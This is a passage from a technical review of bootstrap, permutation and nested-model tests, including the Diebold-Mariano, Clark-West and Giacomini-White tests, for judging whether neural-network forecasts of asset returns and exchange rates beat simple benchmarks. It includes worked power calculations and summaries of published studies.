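If returns are martingale differences, the first term is too, because the forecast $f_t$ is known in advance. It is therefore uncorrelated over time, even if volatility clusters. The second term can be correlated over time, but it is tiny when forecasts are much smaller than returns. White recommends $q = 1$ for differentials that are martingale differences, and used $q = 0.5$ for the S&P 500, which gives blocks averaging two days.

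When a model forecasts five-day returns every day, the forecast periods overlap. If its forecasts also change slowly, the variance of the average differential can be nearly five times the value for independent data. Redrawing single days would then produce false rejections up to about 23% of the time.

Blocks keep only part of the correlation, because two days $k$ days apart stay together with probability $(1-q)^k$. Longer blocks keep more of it, but each resample then has fewer blocks, so the variance estimate is noisier. When $q$ is close to zero, nearly every resample is the whole series starting from a different day. The average of such a resample equals $\bar d$, so its recentred value is zero, and any model with a positive average looks highly significant.

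Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, worked out the best compromise. The bias of the variance estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/b$, where $b$ now stands for the average block length, while its variance grows in proportion to $b/n$. The total error is smallest when $b$ grows with the cube root of $n$, so eight times as much data calls for blocks twice as long. If neighbouring differentials have correlation $\rho$ and the correlation fades geometrically, the rule for the stationary bootstrap is

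$$b = \left(\frac{2|\rho|}{1-\rho^2}\right)^{2/3} n^{1/3}.$$

With 200 observations, this gives blocks of 11.5 periods for a correlation of 0.7 and 2.0 periods for a correlation of 0.1.

This formula includes a later correction. Nordman (2009) found an error in the original rule's calculation of the stationary bootstrap's variance, and Patton, Politis and White (2009) published the right constant in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*. Because of the error, the 2004 paper had put the stationary bootstrap's mean squared error, at the best block lengths, at two to three times that of a bootstrap with fixed-length blocks and wrap-around. The correct figure is about 31% higher. Politis and White also point out that the stationary bootstrap is less sensitive to a badly chosen block length.

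In practice, the researcher must estimate the correlations. The automatic rule finds the lag beyond which they are negligible and gives less weight to correlations near that cut-off. Politis and White give an example in which tiny changes to the definition of "negligible" moved the lag from 6 to 12 or to 1, and they recommend choosing the smallest lag in such cases. Reporting the p-value for several block lengths is sensible.

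Even with well-chosen blocks, the bootstrap can underestimate the variance. In simulations by Patton and colleagues with a correlation of 0.7, the true variance of $\sqrt n$ times the average was 11.1. The stationary bootstrap's estimate averaged 7.7 with 200 observations and 9.1 with 800, while redrawing single periods would give about 2. When the differentials are strongly dependent and the evaluation period is short, the test will therefore still reject too often.

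For a single model, the bootstrap and the Diebold-Mariano test usually agree in large samples. Politis notes that the block bootstrap is essentially valid for an average only when the average is approximately normal in large samples, a condition that can fail when the benchmark is a special case of the network. The bootstrap has a greater advantage with many models, because no simple formula gives how much the best of many correlated averages varies by chance.

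### How much data a small edge needs

A short calculation gives the test's power for a perfect forecaster. Suppose that $y_t = m_t + e_t$, where $m_t$ is the predictable part and $e_t$ is the surprise, both with mean zero. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of $y_t$ and $R^2$ the share of it that comes from $m_t$. The benchmark forecasts zero, and the model is as good as possible, so it forecasts $m_t$ exactly. The loss differential is

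$$d_t = (m_t + e_t)^2 - e_t^2 = m_t^2 + 2 m_t e_t.$$

Its expected value is $R^2\sigma^2$. When $R^2$ is small, nearly all of its variation comes from the second term, whose standard deviation is about $2\sqrt{R^2}\,\sigma^2$. Dividing the expected value by the standard error gives the expected test statistic:

$$\frac{R^2 \sigma^2}{2\sqrt{R^2}\,\sigma^2/\sqrt n} = \frac{\sqrt{n R^2}}{2}.$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the statistic exceeds 1.645. For the statistic to exceed that value 80% of the time, its expected value must be 0.842 higher, or about 2.49, which requires $nR^2 \approx 24.7$. If 0.5% of the variance of daily returns is predictable, the test needs about 4,950 observations, or about 20 years of trading days. It needs about 10 years if 1% is predictable, and nearly a century if 0.1% is.

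Most published evaluation periods are far shorter. Kuan and Liu's longest was 150 days. Over that period, a forecaster that captured all the predictable variation in a series with an $R^2$ of 0.5% would have about an 11% chance of a significant result. White's best model reduced the squared error by about 1.2% over 758 days. If 1.2% had been the truly predictable share and White had tested only that model, the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis would have been about 44%.

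Testing a trained network takes more data than these figures suggest, because the network estimates $m_t$ with error. Suppose its forecast is $m_t$ plus an unrelated error whose variance is half that of $m_t$. The expected differential falls by half and the variance of the differentials rises by half, so the test needs six times as many observations. With an $R^2$ of 0.5%, that is about 118 years of trading days.

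## Retraining the network on data with no predictability

Resampling the daily losses does not change the trained network, so the p-value reflects only chance variation in the evaluation days. Different training days would also have given the network different weights. To measure that effect, a researcher has to resample the series itself and retrain the network. Random starting weights add further variation, which the researcher can isolate by retraining on the same data from new starting weights.

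Retraining becomes a significance test when the redrawn data obey the null hypothesis:

1. Train the network on the training part of the real series and record its score on the evaluation part, such as its average loss differential.
2. Generate an artificial series of the same length that resembles the real one but has no predictability.
3. Split it at the same point, train a new network on it from new random weights, and score it in the same way. If the benchmark is a historical mean, compute that again too.
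4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times. If $b$ of the artificial scores are at least as good as the real one, the p-value is $(1+b)/(B+1)$.

The scores need no recentring, because the artificial series already obey the null hypothesis.

Ai and Niu (2026), in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation*, state that such a p-value is valid at any sample size if, under the null hypothesis, rearranging the data leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as reordering does for IID observations. The real score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores. White's proof for fixed forecasts requires the network's weights to converge to fixed values, but this result does not. It also holds however badly the model fits, so poor training lowers the test's power without affecting its size.

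The researcher has to repeat every step that used the data. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffled the patients' outcomes 200 times and reran the whole analysis each time, including the search for model settings. The smallest possible p-value was therefore $1/201$, or about 0.005. If the settings had been chosen on the real data and only the final training repeated, the real data would have had an advantage over the shuffled data.

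### Why retraining can give a different answer

A network trained on an unpredictable series usually does worse than the benchmark, because it fits noise. Suppose the changes are IID with mean zero and variance 1, the benchmark forecasts zero, and the network behaves like a linear regression with 20 weights fitted to 1,000 days. Its forecasts are noise with a variance of about $20/1{,}000 = 0.02$, so its expected loss differential is −0.02. Over 250 evaluation days, the scores of networks trained on such series have a standard deviation of about 0.019.

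Suppose the network trained on the real series scores +0.012, a 1.2% reduction in squared error. This score is only 0.67 standard errors above zero, and resampling the losses gives a p-value of about 0.25. But the score is 1.7 standard deviations above −0.02, so retraining gives a p-value of about 0.05.

Both results can be right. Resampling the losses tests whether this network forecasts better than the benchmark, which matters to someone who wants to use the network, while retraining tests whether the series is unpredictable. A network can pick up a real pattern and still forecast worse than the benchmark if errors in its estimated weights increase the loss by more than the pattern reduces it.

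### Artificial series for each null hypothesis

If the null hypothesis is that changes are IID, the researcher can shuffle them into a random order. The shuffled series has the same changes as the real one, so it ends at the same level. Levich and Thomas (1991), in *The Significance of Technical Trading-Rule Profits in the Foreign Exchange Market*, used thousands of randomly reordered exchange-rate series to test trading rules. Similarly, Skabar and Cloete, in *Neural Networks, Financial Trading and the EMH*, compared neural networks' trading returns on four price series with their returns on random walks built from each series' own daily returns. For some of the series, the networks' returns were significantly higher on the real prices than on the random walks.

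Shuffling also destroys volatility clustering, which can make a test reject too often. For example, if a model always forecasts a small fixed fraction of the last change and volatility clusters, its larger forecasts tend to fall on turbulent days, so its score varies more. If the changes have a kurtosis of 6 (a measure of how fat their tails are, which is 3 for a normal distribution) and the squares of neighbouring changes have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average loss differential is twice its value in shuffled data. A 5% test with a threshold from shuffled data then rejects about 12% of the time, even though the changes are martingale differences. Skabar and Cloete's random walks had no volatility clustering, so their result is evidence against IID returns and weaker evidence that the direction of returns is predictable.

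The researcher can test for martingale differences by keeping the changes in order and multiplying each by +1 or −1 with equal probability. This randomizes the direction of each change but keeps its size, and therefore the volatility clustering. The test is exact if, given the sizes of all the changes, every sign is a fair coin toss. Martingale differences need not meet this condition. Their distribution can be skewed, with many small gains and a few large losses. In share prices, falls also tend to raise later volatility more than rises do, and sign flips erase that link.

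The wild bootstrap is a more general method that multiplies each change by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. Hong and Lee used a two-point version that preserves skewness. The weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\sqrt5}{2} \approx -0.618 & \text{with probability } 0.724, \\[2ex] \dfrac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 1.618 & \text{with probability } 0.276. \end{cases}$$

A rise of 2% becomes either a fall of 1.24% or a rise of 3.24%. The weights satisfy $E(w) = 0$, $E(w^2) = 1$ and $E(w^3) = 1$, so the new change has an expected value of zero and the same expected square and cube as the original.

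The random weights that keep the skewness have $E(w^4) = 2$, which makes the squares noisier and cuts the autocorrelation of squared changes by more than half. Sign flips leave that autocorrelation unchanged, so they suit symmetric series with strong volatility clustering. Hong and Lee checked their choice on simulated martingale differences with volatility clustering. With 300 resamples, the wild bootstrap gave their tests for martingale differences about the right size, though those tests did not involve training a network.

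Both methods remove the drift. If the null hypothesis allows a constant average change, the researcher should subtract the average change first and add it back after multiplying. Otherwise a network that has learned only the drift will look better on the real series than on the artificial ones. If the network's inputs are past changes, those inputs must also come from the artificial series.

### How much the random start matters

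LeBaron and Weigend's experiment on New York Stock Exchange volume separated the effect of how the data were divided from the effect of random choices in training. They used 6,230 days of data, from December 1962 to September 1987, to forecast each day's turnover relative to its average over the previous 100 days. The 12 inputs were the last three values of each of four series: volume, the market's return, the absolute size of that return and a volatility estimate. They divided the data at random 2,523 times, each time drawing 1,500 days for evaluation and another 1,500 for deciding when to stop training, and training on the rest. They also drew the starting weights, the number of hidden units (two to six) and several training settings at random.

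LeBaron and Weigend used histograms to show that scores varied less across networks than across divisions of the data. They gave no variances, but another of their results implies that starting weights and settings accounted for at most 12% of the variance in the network's scores. Across the divisions, the network's score had a correlation of 0.936 with the score of a linear model. The linear model has no random start, so whatever the two scores have in common must come from the division of the data. This common part accounts for $0.936^2$, or 88%, of the variance.

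The networks may have varied so little because they were all nearly linear. LeBaron and Weigend (1997), in *A Bootstrap Evaluation of the Effect of Data Splitting*, found that stopping training early gave a network very close to a linear model for each division of the data.

The random start probably matters more when a series is hardly predictable. In Kraehenbuehl and Osterrieder's Bitcoin experiment, 50 runs on the same data ranged from 49% to 54.5% correct, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points between runs. Over 598 days, the accuracy of a forecaster with no skill has a standard deviation of 2.0 points from all sources of luck together. On these figures, the random start contributes roughly a third of the variance.

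The retraining test accounts for this luck if each artificial series gets the same treatment as the real one. A researcher who reports the average or the best of ten runs on the real series should compute the same statistic from ten runs on every artificial series.

Training more networks on the same history does not add evidence about the series. In LeBaron and Weigend's experiment, the share of variance that the network left unexplained averaged 0.996 times the linear model's share, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across divisions of the data. They reported a t statistic of 12.6 for this difference, treating the 2,523 divisions as independent samples. But all the divisions reuse the same 6,230 days, and four times as many divisions would have doubled the statistic. On squared error, the average ratio was 1.003 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and the same calculation gives a t statistic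 of about 7.5 in favour of the linear model. LeBaron and Weigend concluded that the networks did not improve on linear models.

### Testing whether a network's inputs matter

A network can forecast only if at least one of its inputs affects its output. White and the economist Jeff Racine based a test on this in *Statistical inference, the bootstrap, and neural-network modeling* (2001). Their null hypothesis is that the slope (partial derivative) of the output with respect to an input is zero at all input values. If the inputs are past changes and all the slopes are zero, the forecast is a constant.

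Palma and Sartoris (2016), in *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, set out the test step by step. Let $f_i(x, w)$ be the slope with respect to input $i$ when the inputs are $x$ and the weights are $w$, and let $I$ be the set of inputs to test. The statistic adds up the squared slopes over all $n$ observations, using the trained weights $\hat w$:

$$T = \sum_{t=1}^{n} m(X_t, \hat w), \qquad m(x, w) = \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x, w)^2.$$

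Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling, as they could if the output were a U-shaped function of the input.

Estimated slopes are never exactly zero, so $T$ is positive even when the null hypothesis is true. To find out how large it gets by chance, the researcher draws $n$ pairs of inputs and outcomes with replacement and retrains the network on them to get new weights $w^*$. The bootstrap statistic is

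$$T^* = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[ m(X_t, w^*) - m(X_t, \hat w) - \nabla m(X_t, \hat w)'\,(w^* - \hat w) \Big],$$

where $\nabla m$ is the vector of derivatives of $m$ with respect to the weights. Palma and Sartoris repeated this 1,000 times and compared $T$ with the results.

The redrawn pairs keep whatever relationship the data contain, so the two subtractions have to impose the null hypothesis. A model with one weight, $f = wx$, shows how they do it. Its slope is $w$, so $m = w^2$ and $T = n\hat w^2$. The bootstrap statistic is

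$$T^* = n\big[w^{*2} - \hat w^2 - 2\hat w(w^* - \hat w)\big] = n(w^* - \hat w)^2.$$

$T^*$ measures how far the resampled weight lies from the estimated one, as recentring does. If $\hat w = 0.30$ and $w^* = 0.35$, $T^*$ is $0.0025n$. Subtracting only the observed statistic would give $0.0325n$, 13 times too large.

Retraining starts from $\hat w$ instead of random weights. La Rocca and Perna (2015), in *Model Selection for Neural Network Models*, explain that different sets of weights can give identical forecasts, for example when two hidden units swap places. From a random start, $w^*$ could be far from $\hat w$ even if the forecasts were almost the same, and the formula would give a meaningless number. Starting from $\hat w$ is also quicker, but the p-value then does not reflect variation between random starts.

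The theory behind the test assumes that the training problem has a single best solution apart from such rearrangements. This assumption fails when no input matters, because a network can produce a constant by setting the weight on each hidden unit to zero, and the weights inside the hidden units can then take any value. The large-sample theory therefore does not cover a completely unpredictable series. White and Racine reported that their tests had reasonable size and power in a small simulation.

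Palma and Sartoris applied the test to 179 monthly values of the Brazilian exchange rate, from 1999 to 2013. They tried networks with one to ten past changes as inputs and one to ten hidden units, using ten random starts for each combination. A criterion that penalizes extra weights selected a network with one past change and two hidden units, which had a p-value of 0.053. The network that fitted the sample best had ten past changes, 25 weights and a p-value of 0.036. They concluded that the market was inefficient and that traders could earn unusual profits. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they chose both networks by searching the same data they used for the test. They also did not evaluate forecasts on later months or allow for trading costs.

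Testing inputs one by one instead of together gives several p-values, and the chance of a false rejection grows with the number of inputs. La Rocca and Perna (2008), in *A multiple testing procedure for input variable selection in neural networks*, note that Bonferroni-type rules are conservative because they ignore the dependence between the tests. They instead compared each input's average squared slope with a threshold for the largest such value among all the inputs, and recalculated the threshold for the remaining inputs after each round of rejections. In a simulated dataset with ten inputs, four of which mattered, the first threshold was 1.36 and only one input passed it, with a value of 4.16. The second threshold was 0.50, and the other three relevant inputs passed it with values of about 1.0. No irrelevant input had a value above 0.015. This was a single dataset with a strong signal,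 so it is little evidence of how the procedure would perform on the weak signals in financial data.

White and Racine found that past exchange rates appeared to contain information that could improve forecasts, but the predictive relationships changed over time. If that is right, an input can be significant in the training period and useless in the next. But false positives would look similar, because the inputs that seemed to matter would also change between periods.

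Racine builds the null hypothesis into the artificial data in *Consistent Significance Testing for Nonparametric Regression*. The method is designed for kernel regression, which forecasts by averaging the outcomes of observations with similar inputs. Racine fits the model with the tested inputs held at their averages, redraws the errors, and adds them to the fitted values. If the test covers all the inputs, the fitted value is a constant and the artificial outcomes are redrawn changes. The method leaves the inputs unchanged, so past changes used as inputs no longer match the artificial outcomes.

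Shuffling a single input is less reliable, because it also destroys that input's relationship with the other inputs. Ai and Niu show that dividing each score by its own standard error, recomputed after every shuffle, can make such a test approximately valid in large samples. Their proofs assume that observations are independent and that refitting is stable after shuffling. They prove this stability for ordinary linear regression and several penalized versions, but not for neural networks.

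### The cost of retraining

White and Racine's networks had few weights, and a modern computer can retrain one in a fraction of a second. If a network takes a minute to train, retraining it on 999 artificial series takes about 17 hours on one machine, and averaging over ten random starts for each series takes about a week. Racine recommended 1,000 resamples and another 100 within each to estimate a standard error, which requires over 100,000 fits.

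Models that are linear in the outcomes don't need to be refitted for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The test fits simple classifiers to the model's internal activations and refits them on shuffled labels. With 24 layers, five-fold cross-validation and 1,000 shuffles, this would take about 125,000 fits. But if a classifier is linear in the labels, one matrix converts labels into fitted values, and it does not change when the labels do. Each shuffle then needs only a multiplication, and the whole test takes seconds on a laptop. Logistic classifiers and neural networks have to be refitted for every shuffle.

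Some recent tests of network inputs avoid retraining. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI*, use the average squared slope, as White and Racine did, but derive its large-sample distribution mathematically. They treat the network as a function instead of a set of weights, so the test still works when different weights give the same forecasts. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes independent observations with errors unrelated to the inputs. Volatility clustering violates that assumption when the inputs are past returns.

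The test in *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) can be applied to any trained model. It replaces one input with a reference value, such as the input's average in the training data, and measures how much the loss rises for each evaluation observation. A sign test then checks whether the median rise is above zero. The p-value is exact in samples of any size if the observations are independent, but it applies only to that trained network.

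Testing the median loss difference can be misleading for returns. Suppose the price has a 90% chance of falling by 0.1 and a 10% chance of rising by 0.9. A forecast of −0.1 has a lower squared loss than a forecast of zero 90% of the time, so it looks better by the median. But its average squared loss is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the zero forecast.

When retraining is the only option, a researcher can save time by using fewer artificial series. With 19, a test at the 5% level rejects only if the score on the real data beats all 19 artificial scores, and its size is still exact. A test that would have 80% power with an unlimited number of series has about 72% with 19 and about 78% or 79% with 99.

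Training a pretrained model hundreds of times would take far too much computation, but testing it on one target series does not require that. If researchers use the model without adjusting its weights, they can feed it the artificial histories and score its forecasts. If they adjust the weights to the target series, they have to repeat only that adjustment on each artificial series. But the original training data may include the real series and cannot include the artificial ones. A model that memorized part of the real history could then score better on the real series than on every artificial one, even if the real series is unpredictable.

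## When the benchmark is a special case of the network

If the output weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_q$ of a feedforward network are all zero, its hidden units have no effect and it forecasts the constant $\beta_0$ every day. The historical-mean benchmark is therefore a special case of the network, as is the no-change forecast, for which $\beta_0$ is also zero. Economists call such a pair of models nested. When nothing is predictable, the best possible network is the benchmark, so a test of their losses compares two identical forecasts.

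### Why the usual statistic fails

With the best possible weights, the loss differential on an unpredictable series would be zero every day. Its average and standard error would both be zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic, which is their ratio, would be undefined. A trained network has estimated weights, so its forecasts differ a little from the benchmark's and the statistic is defined. But as the training data grow, the average and standard error shrink at the same rate, and Clark and McCracken (2009) explain in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* that the ratio does not approach a normal distribution. Its limiting distribution depends on the number of extra weights and on the length of the evaluation period relative to the training period.

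Errors in the estimated weights also push the average in one direction. The network's error $y_t - f_t$ equals $(y_t - b_t) - (f_t - b_t)$, so

$$d_t = 2(y_t - b_t)(f_t - b_t) - (f_t - b_t)^2.$$

If the benchmark is zero and the series is unpredictable, the first term averages zero, because nothing known in advance is related to $y_t$. The second term is never positive. The network's mean squared error is therefore higher than the benchmark's, on average, by the variance of the network's forecasts. In the last section's example, the network's forecasts are noise with a variance of 0.02, so its mean squared error is 1.02, compared with 1.00 for the benchmark.

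With this handicap, the test almost never rejects. Over 250 evaluation days, the average differential has a standard error of about 0.018, so the statistic centres on −1.1 instead of zero. A one-sided test at the 10% level requires a statistic above 1.282, so it rejects slightly less than 1% of the time. Over 1,000 days, the statistic centres on −2.2 and the test rejects less than 0.1% of the time.

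The test can also miss real predictability. Suppose that 2% of the variance of the series is predictable and that the network's forecast is the predictable part plus unrelated noise of the same variance. The gain from the signal and the loss from the noise cancel, so the expected differential is zero. The test then rejects about 10% of the time however long the evaluation period is, although 2% predictability would be large for daily returns.

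### The Clark-West adjustment

The remedy in Clark and West (2006), *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, is to add the noise term back:

$$d_t^{\text{adj}} = d_t + (f_t - b_t)^2 = 2(y_t - b_t)(f_t - b_t).$$

The researcher divides the average of $d_t^{\text{adj}}$ by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis if the ratio exceeds 1.282 (10% level) or 1.645 (5% level). For multi-step forecasts, the standard error has to allow for correlation over time. In the example with 2% predictability, the adjusted differential has an expected value of 0.04, and a test at the 10% level rejects about 97% of the time with 1,000 days of data.

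Clark and West checked the method in 48 sets of simulations, with 5,000 simulated histories in each. They modelled some on monthly stock returns and others on quarterly economic growth, and varied the lengths of the training and evaluation periods. When the extra predictors were useless, the adjusted test at a nominal 10% level rejected between 5% and 10% of the time in every set, with a median of 8.0%. The median for the unadjusted test was 0.8%. A bootstrap of the adjusted statistic came closest to 10%, with a median of 9.6%, but it had the advantage of using the correct form of the model.

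In one design, the larger model was correct and could explain about 5% of the variance of returns. With 120 months of training data and 360 months of evaluation data, the unadjusted test detected this predictability 3.1% of the time, the adjusted test 19.0% and the bootstrap 27.0%. Even the bootstrap would usually miss an effect of this size with 30 years of monthly evaluation data.

The adjusted average also shows whether the network would be useful in combination with the benchmark. Suppose a forecaster uses $b_t + \lambda(f_t - b_t)$, which puts a weight $\lambda$ on the network. If $V$ is the average of $(f_t - b_t)^2$ over the evaluation period, the weight with the lowest squared error is

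$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar d}{2V}.$$

The unadjusted average $\bar d$ is positive only if the best weight is more than one half, whereas the adjusted average $\bar d + V$ is positive if that weight is more than zero. When the best weight is zero, forecasters say that the benchmark "encompasses" the larger model, and Clark and West note that their statistic also tests for encompassing.

They forecast US economic growth over 80 quarters, from 1985 to 2004, with a model that used only the previous quarter's growth and a larger one that added an index of economic activity. They re-estimated both on a moving window, and the mean squared errors were 3.89 for the small model and 3.93 for the large one. $V$ was about 1, so the best weight on the large model was about 0.48, and a nearly even mix of the two forecasts would have had an error of about 3.65. The adjusted t statistic was 2.07.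 For monthly stock returns from 1964 to 2004, a model with the dividend-price ratio had an error of 19.57, compared with 18.92 for a constant. The best weight on the larger model was about 0.02, and the adjusted t statistic was 0.04.

In general, the adjusted statistic is only approximately normal. Clark and West rely on tables of its large-sample distribution for 1 to 20 extra predictors and for evaluation periods between a tenth and 20 times as long as the training period. In nearly all of the 400 cases, a threshold of 1.282 gives a test with a true size between 5% and 10%. They stress that they have no formal proof, and the tables assume linear models fitted by least squares. The tables don't cover Kuan and Liu's largest network, which is nonlinear and has 49 weights.

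When the benchmark always forecasts zero, the adjusted differential is $2 f_t y_t$, twice the profit of a trader who holds $f_t$ units. This product is a martingale difference whenever the changes are, whatever method produced $f_t$. The normal approximation then needs a long evaluation period that is not dominated by a few days, but the network's weights need not converge.

This protection disappears when the benchmark is an estimated historical mean. Suppose the network always forecasts the true mean $\mu$, while the benchmark estimates it with some error. The expected adjusted differential is then twice the average squared estimation error. A pretrained model that has learned from many series to forecast small changes might therefore pass the test without predicting any variation in the changes.

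### Weights that the data cannot determine

When a hidden unit's output weight is zero, the weights inside the unit can take any value, so they are not identified under the null hypothesis. Linear models do not have this problem.

Training still sets these weights, usually to values that let the hidden unit fit chance patterns in the training data. The number of weights can therefore be a misleading measure of how much noise the network fits.

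The nonlinearity test by Lee, White and Granger avoids this by drawing the weights inside the hidden units at random and never training them. The network is then linear in its output weights, so an ordinary regression test can check whether those are zero. Lee, Xi and Zhang (2012), in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, found that the result can depend heavily on the random draw. The original simulations did not reveal this because they averaged over many artificial datasets, whereas a researcher with one real series makes a single draw. With 20 hidden units, different draws on the same 200 observations gave very different p-values. The p-values became stable with 1,000 units, which the test condenses into three combinations before running the regression.

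### Is there information, or is the forecast better?

The last section separated the question of whether a series is predictable from the question of whether a trained network beats the benchmark. Economists call these the population question and the finite-sample question, and for nested models the answers often differ. The Clark-West test addresses the population question, which is whether the network would beat the benchmark with the best possible weights.

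The earlier network, which forecasts +0.5 or −0.5 when the conditional mean is +0.1 or −0.1, has an average unadjusted differential of −0.15 and an average adjusted differential of +0.10. With enough data, the adjusted test will correctly detect that the network's inputs contain information, but the network's unscaled forecasts are still less accurate than the benchmark's. A significant Clark-West statistic is therefore not proof that a network "outperforms" the benchmark. Multiplying this network's forecasts by the best weight, $\lambda = 0.2$, makes them equal to the conditional mean.

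Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster choosing between two forecasts should care about the finite-sample question. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, meaning the model, the way it is estimated and the amount of data used. Their theory lets the evaluation period grow while capping the length of the training window. Estimation noise therefore never disappears, so the two forecasts never become identical and the variance of the loss differential stays above zero. The same test works for nested and non-nested models, and for estimators that other theories exclude, such as Bayesian ones.

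In its simplest form, the Giacomini-White test is a Diebold-Mariano test with a different interpretation. Under its null hypothesis, the method and the benchmark have the same expected loss, including the effect of estimation noise. Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter null hypothesis, that nothing known today helps predict which forecast will do better tomorrow. To test it, they multiply each loss differential by variables known in advance, such as the previous differential, and test whether the products have mean zero.

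They proved that, under squared loss, the stricter hypothesis holds only if the two forecasts are identical or the conditional mean lies exactly halfway between them. If the series is unpredictable and the benchmark forecasts zero, the conditional mean is zero, so the hypothesis is false on every day that the network forecasts anything else. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, question whether the hypothesis can be valid when the forecasts use estimated parameters, whether or not the models are nested. They offer a valid test of the weaker claim that two forecasts from moving windows are equally accurate on average.

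For the population question, there is an argument against out-of-sample tests altogether. Suppose a researcher fits linear regressions to the first $n_0$ of $n$ observations, forecasts the rest one step ahead and refits the models as data arrive. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed that when the error variance is constant, the larger model's total advantage, divided by that variance, is approximately

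$$W_n - W_{n_0} - k \ln(n/n_0).$$

Here $k$ is the number of extra predictors and $W$ is the Wald statistic, which measures how far their estimated coefficients are from zero. $W_n$ uses all the data and $W_{n_0}$ uses only the first part. The out-of-sample comparison therefore subtracts the evidence in the first part of the data from the total, and it has less power than a conventional test on the full sample.

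This argument is weaker for neural networks. It assumes that the researcher fixed the list of predictors in advance, which is not true after a search over network designs. It also assumes that the coefficients have an ordinary distribution, but this fails when the weights are unidentified.

### Fixed, rolling and recursive estimation

Under a fixed scheme, researchers train the forecasting model once on the first $R$ observations and use the same weights throughout. Under a rolling scheme, they retrain it as each new observation arrives, using only the latest $R$. Under a recursive scheme, they also retrain it with each new observation, but on all the data so far.

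The estimation scheme affects how much estimation noise adds to the network's forecast error. Consider a model with 20 weights that first trains on 1,000 days and then forecasts another 1,000 days. On an unpredictable series with a variance of 1, its squared error exceeds that of a zero benchmark by about 0.020 a day under the fixed and rolling schemes. Under the recursive scheme, Hansen and Timmermann's formula gives a total excess of $20 \ln 2 = 13.9$, or 0.014 a day, because the estimates improve as the data grow.

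These figures are also break-even points. With a rolling window, about 2% of the variance must be predictable for the larger model to match the benchmark, and with recursive estimation about 1.4%. Clark and McCracken built a bootstrap test on this idea. Their null hypothesis is that the extra predictors contain some information, but only enough to offset the error from estimating their coefficients. The bootstrap therefore generates artificial data with weak predictability instead of none. Their theory applies only to linear models, but unlike Giacomini and White's, it allows recursive estimation.

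The recursive scheme makes the best use of the data if the series never changes, while a rolling window adapts to change but discards old information. Both can take a lot of computation for a large network, since 1,000 evaluation days may mean 1,000 training runs. Retraining less often is acceptable, as White noted that infrequent updates do not invalidate the bootstrap.

### When estimation error can be ignored

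White's Theorem 2.3 gives precise versions of the two conditions described earlier. If either holds, a researcher can resample the losses of an estimated model without retraining it. If the forecasts use no estimated weights, neither condition is necessary.

Small errors in the weights have no first-order effect if training minimizes the same loss used for scoring, because the slope of a loss is zero at its minimum. The evaluation period can then be long. For instance, if the average block length grows with the cube root of the number $n$ of evaluation days, $n$ may grow almost as fast as $R^3$. If the slope is not zero, the evaluation period must be short enough that $(n/R)\log\log R$ approaches zero as the data grow.

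The background assumptions are harder to satisfy. The weights must converge, which is doubtful with random starts and random training batches, and their estimation errors must behave like averages of many small random terms. The loss must be twice differentiable in the weights, and the loss differentials, evaluated at the limiting weights, must have a positive variance. Nesting violates this last condition even for a tiny, perfectly trained network.

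Large networks often fail the other conditions of White's proof too. Researchers often stop training early or penalize large weights, so the fitted weights do not minimize the loss used to score the forecasts, and the slope of that loss need not be zero there. Many networks use hidden units that output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, a function with a kink at zero. Some have more weights than the series has observations. White's proof does not cover such networks, though the bootstrap may still give correct answers for them.

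Freezing the weights avoids the difficulty. The researcher trains the network once, on data that end before the evaluation period, and then holds the weights fixed. The network is then a fixed formula that turns past data into forecasts, so the part of the theorem without estimated weights applies. The benchmark's constant must also be frozen. White mentions this use, a test of a trained network against a model with no hidden units. The variance of the differentials is positive as long as the network's forecasts differ from the benchmark's, regardless of how the network was trained or whether training converged.

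The p-value then applies only to that network with those weights. To test whether the inputs have predictive information, a researcher can apply the Clark-West adjustment to the same frozen forecasts.

Rolling windows also avoid the problem, because each set of weights is estimated from a limited span of data and does not need to converge. Recursive estimation cannot avoid it this way, because the weights keep changing as the training data grow.

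### Repairs for estimated models

When the researcher scores forecasts with a different loss from the one used in training, estimation error adds to the variance of the test statistic unless the evaluation period is short. Such a mismatch is common with networks, which usually train on squared error while their users care about direction or trading profit. White's test of directional accuracy had this problem, and its loss was also discontinuous because each forecast counted as either right or wrong. He relied on simulations to argue that the bootstrap still worked well.

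*The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) describes a bootstrap that accounts for estimation error by re-estimating the model on each resample. Under the recursive scheme, early observations enter more training sets than late ones, but a block bootstrap draws all dates equally often, so the re-estimated weights are biased. Adding a correction to the training objective in each resample, similar to recentring, fixes this. The bootstrap still does not help when the two models coincide.

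For that case, Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models*, developed a bootstrap that imposes the null hypothesis on the data. For one-step forecasts, it works as follows:

1. Fit a model with all the predictors to the whole series and save its errors.
2. Multiply each error by a random number from a standard normal distribution.
3. Fit the benchmark and add the randomized errors to its fitted values, which gives an artificial series that only the benchmark's predictors can explain.
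4. Keep the original predictors, refit every model on the artificial series as in the real evaluation, and compute the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the real statistic exceeds the chosen percentile of the artificial ones.

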